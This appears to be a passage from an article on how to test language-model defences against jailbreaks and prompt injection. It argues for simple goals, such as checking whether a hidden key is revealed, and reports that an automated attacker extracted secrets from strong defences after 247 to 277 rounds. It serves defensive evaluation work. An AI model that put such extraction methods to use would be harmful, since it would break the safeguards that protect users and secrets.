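Schwinn and colleagues propose making the proof easier by starting with simpler goals. A test could check whether the model has produced a slur or revealed a hidden key, rather than whether an answer is harmful. A program can do this without a judge. They also point to the public rankings of image defences, which excluded methods that were hard to evaluate, such as those that relied on randomness. Rando and colleagues likewise call for small, formal problems, arguing that a field that cannot solve these has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

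A defence that protects a key may do nothing to stop a model from giving dangerous advice, so passing such a test would be only a first step. Failing it would be more informative, because a judge's error could not explain the result.

A simple goal also doesn't guarantee a strong attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an automated attacker tried to extract secrets. The strongest defences that relied on the model lasted between 247 and 277 rounds before they leaked almost everything, so a tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have recommended them.
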